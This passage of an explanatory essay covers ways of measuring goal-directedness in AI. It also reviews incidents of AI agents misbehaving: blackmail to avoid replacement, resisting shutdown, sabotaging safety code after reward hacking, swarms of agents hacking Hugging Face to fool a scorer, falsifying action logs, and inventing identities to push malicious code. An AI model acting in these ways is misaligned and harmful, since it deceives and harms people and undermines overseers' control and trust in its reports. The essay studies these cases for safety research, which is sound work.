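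With four candidate actions, a person could read the list and spot the problem. A useful agent might consider millions, and something has to propose them. If that is an ordinary language model, any hidden goals it acquired in training return to the system, and the guardrail has to catch the harmful plans that result. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 different harmful plans gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Separate safety filters also have theoretical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter outside a model can always catch harmful requests or outputs.

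A visible goal still helps. If the program locks out the staff, investigators can trace the decision to a goal, a list of options and an incomplete definition of harm, and correct all three. If the goal were hidden, they would first have to discover that it existed. This advantage lasts only while the predictor has no goals of its own, and the bank would have a commercial reason to train it on which of its recommendations kept the bank open. Bengio and colleagues warn that training a predictor on the results of its own advice brings back the pressure to steer the world, which their design removes. The code would look the same, with its goal still written in one line, but the predictor might now have a hidden goal of its own.

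## How goal-directedness is measured

Bengio and colleagues claim that a predictor can lack preferences about outcomes, while Soares claims that the ability to do long tasks comes with wanting things. Testing either claim requires a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. The people who debated Soares's post, for example, couldn't agree on how to measure whether an AI was "tool-like".

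Researchers lack a definition of goal-directedness, so they often use a system's time horizon instead. This is the length of the tasks the system completes about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Levine points out that this measure tracks agency through benchmark results without defining what a goal is. A longer horizon could come from better skills, a stronger tendency to pursue the assigned goal, or both.

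### Predicting choices from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues build on Dennett's view that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict its behaviour. They calculate how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility function being tested gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfect maximizer would never move the wrong way, so assuming perfection would predict this mouse badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for any level of competence. For each level, they assume the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which gives

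probability of a move = e^(β × utility of that move) / sum of the same expression over both moves

Here β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better move. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost never makes a mistake. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

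(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

The same calculation for other mice gives these scores:

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so ten perfect choices of this kind would score 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random.

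If researchers don't know what the goal might be, they can search a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, the agent's score for the real goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of acting would now have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. But when a neural network searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

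They also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. Researchers can therefore find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a week, although they may not be able to tell whether tomorrow's state is the agent's final goal or an instrumental one.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes researchers count. If they count a system's own outputs, any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the highest possible score, as would Shah's creature, which wants to make exactly the twitches it makes. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. Researchers can avoid this by counting only outcomes beyond the output, but then they may leave out the outcome the system is pursuing.

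A low score also doesn't show that a system wants nothing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero for outcomes the system can't affect. A conscious person who could not move or communicate at all would score zero for every goal in the outside world, however much she wanted to achieve it. A perfectly contained AI would also score zero for such goals, but its score could rise if it were released.

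### How fully a model uses its abilities

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time might be doing its best with a poor sense of smell, or it might have an excellent nose and not be very hungry. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. They compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

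goal-directedness = (performance − random baseline) / (attainable performance − random baseline)

Suppose a model scores 60 on a task, random actions would score 20, and the model could score 100 if it used its abilities fully. Its goal-directedness is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. A weaker model that also scored 60 but couldn't have done better would get (60 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 1.

Finding out what a model could have scored is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into smaller ones, set in Blocksworld, a simulated world of three to five blocks. They tested each model on the smaller tasks separately.

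| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate instrument, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
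| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All of the above |

For the first task, the researchers recorded the errors a model made when it only had to estimate the height of one block. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. They used the average height of its towers over 10,000 simulations as the model's attainable performance.

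The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Most models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

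Skill and goal-directedness also diverged in other ways. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement when that was its only task, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. No model did the combined task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness there because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

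The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks, and mostly similar in a test where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the scores reflect something about the models as well as the tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though it still fell far short of what it could do. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

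These results are some evidence against a simple version of Soares's claim, since the more skilled models weren't consistently more goal-directed. But tests of eight models stacking simulated blocks are too limited to be conclusive. The models are also old by now, and systems that can complete tasks lasting many hours might score very differently. Everitt and colleagues tried some early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, but these models often invented the simulator's replies.

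The method assumes that a model makes close to a full effort on the small tasks. If it doesn't, researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly or keep its answers short might take few measurements because it was pursuing that goal instead. A low score could therefore come from a model with no strong goals or from one with a strong goal of its own, which is the kind that worries people who expect agents to be dangerous.

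### Changing what actions do

Both methods describe how a system acts in the conditions where researchers observe it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing those conditions. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

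They also use a mouse as their example. It starts between two squares, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times out of four and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse heads left, the probability is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and heading left becomes the better choice. If the mouse has time to learn about the ice and then starts heading left, it was choosing its direction to bring about an effect.

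Another change can separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

The definition has some odd consequences. A thermostat wired to a cooler isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt, but the thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Reinforcement learning counts as an agent while adjusting a network, but the finished network generally doesn't, because it doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects. Many current language-model agents would probably qualify as agents without further training, since they can read about a change during a task and try another method.

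Whether a pure predictor counts as an agent depends on how developers train it and which effects researchers consider. Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's forecasts of a bank run, and developers keep rewarding the predictor for accuracy after publication. If customers stopped panicking at high forecasts, the predictor would learn to make different ones. Together with its training, it would be an agent, because it adapts to its influence on customers.

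Scientist AI's predictor should also update its estimates if new training data showed that customers had become calmer, but it should make the same update even if nobody ever read its answers. Kenton and colleagues' procedure checks for this by cutting a system's output off from its effects and seeing whether the system still responds to the change. If it does, it isn't responding for the sake of those effects. By this test, a predictor with truly consequence-invariant training wouldn't be an agent with respect to the bank.

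A predictor could count as an agent with respect to its own accuracy. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system in which a "critic" predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" follows its advice. Their procedure classifies the critic as an agent whose goal is to predict accurately. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the world, even though the two parts together choose actions for the reward they bring. The same mistake would be easy to make about a predictor inside a scaffold.

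The approach can also reveal influence that designers thought they had removed. Researchers had proposed rewarding a recommendation system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues show that this can fail if developers build the user model from records of how people responded to recommendations. The predicted clicks then depend on how the content changes people, and the system adapts to that.

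MacDermott and colleagues object that the test gives only a yes or a no, and that its result can depend on how researchers draw the causal diagram. But they concede that their own score is also limited, since a goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may predict it poorly in another. They suggest that calculating the score after changes like those to the ice could help distinguish real goals from apparent ones.

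### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are technical. If there is no cheese, an observer can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

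MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero in both cases, which seems right for a measure of evidence. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score, because attainable performance equals the random baseline, which makes the formula divide by zero. These cases are a good reason to test systems where their choices matter, but they don't show that testing is impossible.

A more serious objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse running towards some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or to stop another mouse from getting it. In the cliff experiment, the agent's reward covered four squares, but a goal of only the nearest ones explained its behaviour better. If an AI blocked its administrators' access, it would matter a great deal whether the AI wanted to finish a task first or never to lose control.

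Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when agents interact. If two mice want the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The calculations for such cases grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for measuring AI agents because most of those in use deal with people or other agents.

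Looking inside a system might avoid some of these problems. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agency from a model's internal representations, based on how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognizable form inside a network, because different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Another program, trained to identify a network's task from its weights, did no better than chance.

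This is weak evidence about large language models. The networks were tiny, and the program was given only their raw weights, whereas other researchers look for goals in a network's activity as it processes an input. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the program may have been unsuited to the task.

They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They would rather run realistic simulations of many agents and observe what the agents do.

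### Testing goals that people name in advance

The measures can be useful even if that conclusion is correct. Speed is also relative, but a driver who knows her speed relative to the road can predict when she will arrive. Similarly, researchers can name the goals that worry them, choose the outcomes and situations to test, and see which goal best predicts what the system does next. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures this way if researchers make their assumptions clear.

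Suppose researchers suspect that the newspaper's predictor favours either bank runs or whatever is easiest to predict. They invent 200 cases in which either of two forecasts would be accurate if published. In half the cases, the forecasts give a bank run a 10 or 99 per cent chance, and in the other half, 1 or 90 per cent. The predictor chooses 99 per cent in 80 of the first hundred cases and 1 per cent in 80 of the second hundred. The first result fits both explanations, but the second suggests that the predictor favours whatever is easiest to predict.

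| Suspected goal | Choices that fit it | MacDermott and colleagues' score per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cause bank runs | 100 of 200 | 0 |
| Make the outcome easy to predict | 160 of 200 | 0.19 |

The researchers can predict that the predictor will choose the more confident forecast in about 80 per cent of similar new cases, and then check whether it does. They can do this without deciding whether it really wants predictability or only acts as if it does. They could also run the same test on increasingly capable systems to see whether the scores rise. The debate about Soares's claim lacked this kind of evidence.

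The claim that a system has no goals is harder to test, because researchers can rule out only the goals they test for. A predictor that scored zero for both goals in the table might still favour one particular bank. It might also have recognized the invented cases as a test and chosen differently than it would in a real newspaper.

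## What recent AI agents have done, and how their behaviour is explained

In the best-known experiments on AI agents, researchers invent a situation where a harmful act would help a model finish its task or stay in use, and count how often the model commits it. The results are hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Since the summer of 2026, there has also been evidence from agents that broke into a real company and tried to deceive real people while under evaluation.

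### Blackmail and shutdown experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them access to the emails of fictional companies. In one scenario, the model had the harmless goal of helping American industry. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When the company had no plan to replace the model and no disagreement with its goal, none of the models tried blackmail.

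The story is artificial. Like a thriller, it puts the affair right next to the threat of replacement and leaves the model few other ways to respond. A model that had learned from human fiction might blackmail the executive because blackmail fits the plot. Claude Opus 4's written comments suggest otherwise. When it wrote that the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs, compared with under 7 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. Artificial tests may therefore understate the danger. But the researchers didn't control what the model wrote, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail.

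Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler set-up. A model worked through easy mathematics problems until it saw a warning that asking for the next one would shut down its computer. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs, and in 7 out of 100 when the researchers also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down. In later experiments with more models, the rate reached 97 per cent for some combinations of model and prompt wording.

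Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the model had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority even if the problems were unfinished, it stopped interfering. A model with a strong drive to survive should have kept resisting. Bengio and colleagues describe the result cautiously, as resistance to shutdown by models with incomplete objectives.

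Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain why models resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues found that models disobeyed the instruction to allow shutdown more often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers put their most authoritative instructions. If the models had disobeyed only because it was unclear which instruction took priority, they should have disobeyed less often when it was there.

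In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared research on scheming AI with 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that both relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on controls, and described behaviour in terms of human motives before ruling out simpler explanations.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Neither experiment shows where the models' tendencies came from. Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, the test of written responses described earlier, to find out whether reinforcement learning makes models favour the classic convergent goals. They reported that models optimized directly for results, such as OpenAI's o1, scored higher than models trained mainly on human approval. But these models also differ in size, training data and ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

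In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time.

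The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as readily, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same both times, so reward alone can't account for the sabotage. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on human writing has learned that people who break rules in one area tend to break them in others. Cheating would then fit a dishonest character only when it went against instructions.

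### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

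Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for the others and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many of the recipients passed parts of the work to others.

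The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool such a scorer, although OpenAI had not set one up.

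The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Some agents thought the site's private data might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July one of them found a way in, and others quickly abandoned their own projects to help. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 of the agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining during the busiest hour. Most had more than one:

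| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

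For about 60 of the agents, the main reason was to understand the scorer or get its code. Levine is right that another agent supplied the target, but METR's figures suggest that for most of the agents, hacking Hugging Face was an instrumental goal, which they pursued because they wanted passing scores on tasks that people had given them.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One summed up its reasons for going on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part. Another, which could email the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent to do so. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had asked complied. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none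 that alerted one.

These findings have several limits. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to do most of the reading, and they had no time to check the table's classifications carefully. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. All the cases the team noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out others. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect everything that led to its behaviour.

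### Other incidents

Later that month, AISI had a similar problem in its own hacking tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 times in all. It gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

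| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

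AISI attributes this behaviour mainly to agents persistently pursuing a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hadn't told the agents not to contact real people, and it isn't sure when they understood that the people were real.

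Agents have found ways to communicate in at least one other case. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been using a German message board to communicate while looking up information on the web. Researchers found 18,000 of their posts.

Evidence about ordinary use is less reliable. Common Dreams reports that a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected thousands of posts on X from people who said AI systems had lied to them or disobeyed them. The study found that such incidents were nearly five times as frequent as in the previous October. But the number of posts also depends on how many people use agents and how fashionable it is to complain about them, so the study can't show that any given agent had become more likely to misbehave.

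### Four explanations

Researchers have explained behaviour of this kind in four main ways, which lead to different predictions about what would change it:

| Explanation | Source of the harmful behaviour | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning towards a trained goal | A goal that training left in the model | It continues when the assigned task changes |
| Imitation and reward for approval | Human writing and the preferences of human raters | It varies with the character and social setting that the text suggests |
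| Over-literal pursuit of the task | The user's own instructions | It stops when the task is possible and the limits are clear |
| Incoherent failure | No goal at all | It differs from one attempt to the next |

The first two overlap in Bengio's account. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traces the recent incidents to imitation of human text and rewards for pleasing raters, the two sources that he and his colleagues blame for implicit agency, and to the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason and to complete tasks with tools. He argues that after training, a model keeps acting as if rewards were still coming.

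Bengio's simplest example is flattery. Raters often prefer an answer that agrees with them to a true one, so training on their approval produces models that tell people what they want to hear. Self-preservation could come from instrumental reasoning or from imitating human writing, which is full of characters who want to survive. Bengio also thinks that agents seeking reward will cooperate whenever their goals overlap. He writes that systems "seek" or "try" things only in the behavioural sense.

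Bengio's account is hard to test because it covers so many cases. Blackmail by a model facing replacement could come from imitation, instrumental reasoning or both, and he presents his explanations as hypotheses. The experiment in which Anthropic gave a model permission to cheat shows how researchers could separate the two sources, by keeping the rewards fixed and changing what the behaviour implies about the character.

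### Whether failures are coherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examine the possibility that models usually fail without pursuing anything. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its errors into two parts. Bias is the error that the model makes consistently, and variance is the error that comes from its answers differing between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

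incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a coding agent tries to repair the same program many times, and a share p of its attempts pass a certain check. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is then p. It is 0 for an agent that always fails the check and 0.9 for one that fails it one time in ten.

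Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Longer attempts were more incoherent even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, though they were about as accurate. This suggests that the trend doesn't arise only because harder questions usually involve longer reasoning.

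Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. As the Qwen3 models got bigger, their incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at learning where to go than at keeping to the path.

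Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures will often resemble industrial accidents, and will less often come from consistently pursuing a bad goal. In the blog post announcing the results, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that incoherence increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder.

Critics think the evidence is too weak for this. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the word's usual meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions.

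AISI's tests show why the definition of incoherence matters. Agents running on Mythos 5 stayed within their task in 34 of 43 runs. If staying within the task counts as a pass, their incoherence is 34/43, or about 0.79, so most of the failure would count as random. Yet the agent that invented identities to get its code approved was following a plan, and adjusted it when people objected. An agent that only occasionally pursues a harmful goal is still dangerous on those occasions.

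A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an earlier essay on the same idea, suggested asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is.

Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion in a way that excludes the summer's incidents. They believe that success on their tasks was close to what developers wanted, and they expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will dominate as models improve. ExploitGym's impossible tasks, which an agent could pass only by cheating, are much closer to the second case.

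### Telling the explanations apart

Incoherence explains little about the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked towards the same result for days. But the agents were reading each other's messages, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a shared goal than it would have been if 700 isolated agents had each decided to attack the site.

The way some agents treated their own survival counts against one version of the instrumental explanation. To learn more about the scorer, they ran experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their chances of success, often after concluding that they couldn't pass anyway. Other agents pressed them to go ahead. An agent with survival as a final goal would have refused. Bostrom's argument requires only that survival is useful for achieving some other goal, and it no longer seemed useful in that way for these agents.

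Much of the evidence fits the explanation that agents pursue their tasks too literally. In the shutdown experiment, models stopped interfering once their instructions made the priority clear. AISI's agents used the internet access they had been given but did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, as agents that wanted power for its own sake might have done. However, under this explanation, agents should behave well when they have an achievable task and the right instructions, and some of AISI's agents misbehaved even then.

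It also doesn't explain why agents helped others to their own disadvantage. Several wrote in their reasoning that sharing a discovery was altruistic or fair to their peers, and METR didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Imitation is a natural explanation, because people in a team often behave this way and write about it in similar terms. But most of the agents faced the same obstacle, and nearly all of them wanted a general way to pass, so self-interest would often have led them to cooperate too.

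Many of the agents were interested in altering the record of their actions, but almost none in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record would have seen that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that training may be responsible, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize what models write in their reasoning. The agents may also have taken the idea from the ExploitGym paper. If training is the cause, the agents were responding to the kind of scoring used to train them, as Bengio would expect.

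Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about reward also looks more relevant than it did in 2022. The agent in their argument held a card in front of a camera instead of improving the world, and ExploitGym's agents tried to fool a scorer instead of solving their tasks. But a user who asks for a passing score in effect makes the score the task, so we can't tell from the incident whether the agents wanted high scores in general or only wanted to do what they thought they had been assigned.

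### Longer tasks and lasting goals

Agents can now work on much longer tasks than they could when Soares argued that this ability comes with wanting things. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 250 times the figure for GPT-4.

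These figures are approximate. METR says its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for some recent models by up to a fifth. An agent that succeeds half the time may be far too unreliable for real work. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they measure how well an agent pursues an assigned goal, not whether it has goals of its own.

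The summer's incidents support Soares's more limited claim. ExploitGym's agents kept looking for a way to pass after successive approaches failed, and they recovered from surprises such as losing access to a computer, so in the behavioural sense they wanted to pass. In 2023, Christiano doubted that systems completing longer tasks showed the kind of desires that matter for danger. That doubt is harder to maintain about agents that break into a company. But he also predicted that systems trained to get high reward would come to want reward or something close to it. The agents' interest in the scorer fits Christiano's prediction better than Soares's picture of a machine with a mixture of strange goals unrelated to what its developers intended.

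The more specific predictions from that debate are now poor tests. The deadline for AI to write novels that judges liked as much as ones from a bookshop passed in December 2025, and no blind comparison of whole novels seems to have shown whether AI could do it. By then, the leading models had also had so much reinforcement learning that a success would have been little evidence about a system as tool-like as GPT-4. Soares's prediction concerned models trained only on text from before 1990, and the leading models were all trained on far more recent text.

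Nobody has shown that these agents keep the same goals from one situation to the next. The same models write software, answer questions and summarize documents for millions of people, and they usually do what each user asks. Their ethical limits don't look stable either. During a hacking campaign, OpenAI's agents vetoed one email to a stranger because they considered it social engineering, while an agent running on a different company's model invented people to deceive a programmer.

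The best candidate for a lasting goal is passing whatever test the agent faces. ExploitGym's agents had different tasks, yet nearly all of the agents that METR classified were trying to find out how the scorer worked. If the same tendency appeared in work that nobody was scoring, it would be strong evidence that training had given the model a goal. METR couldn't look for this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
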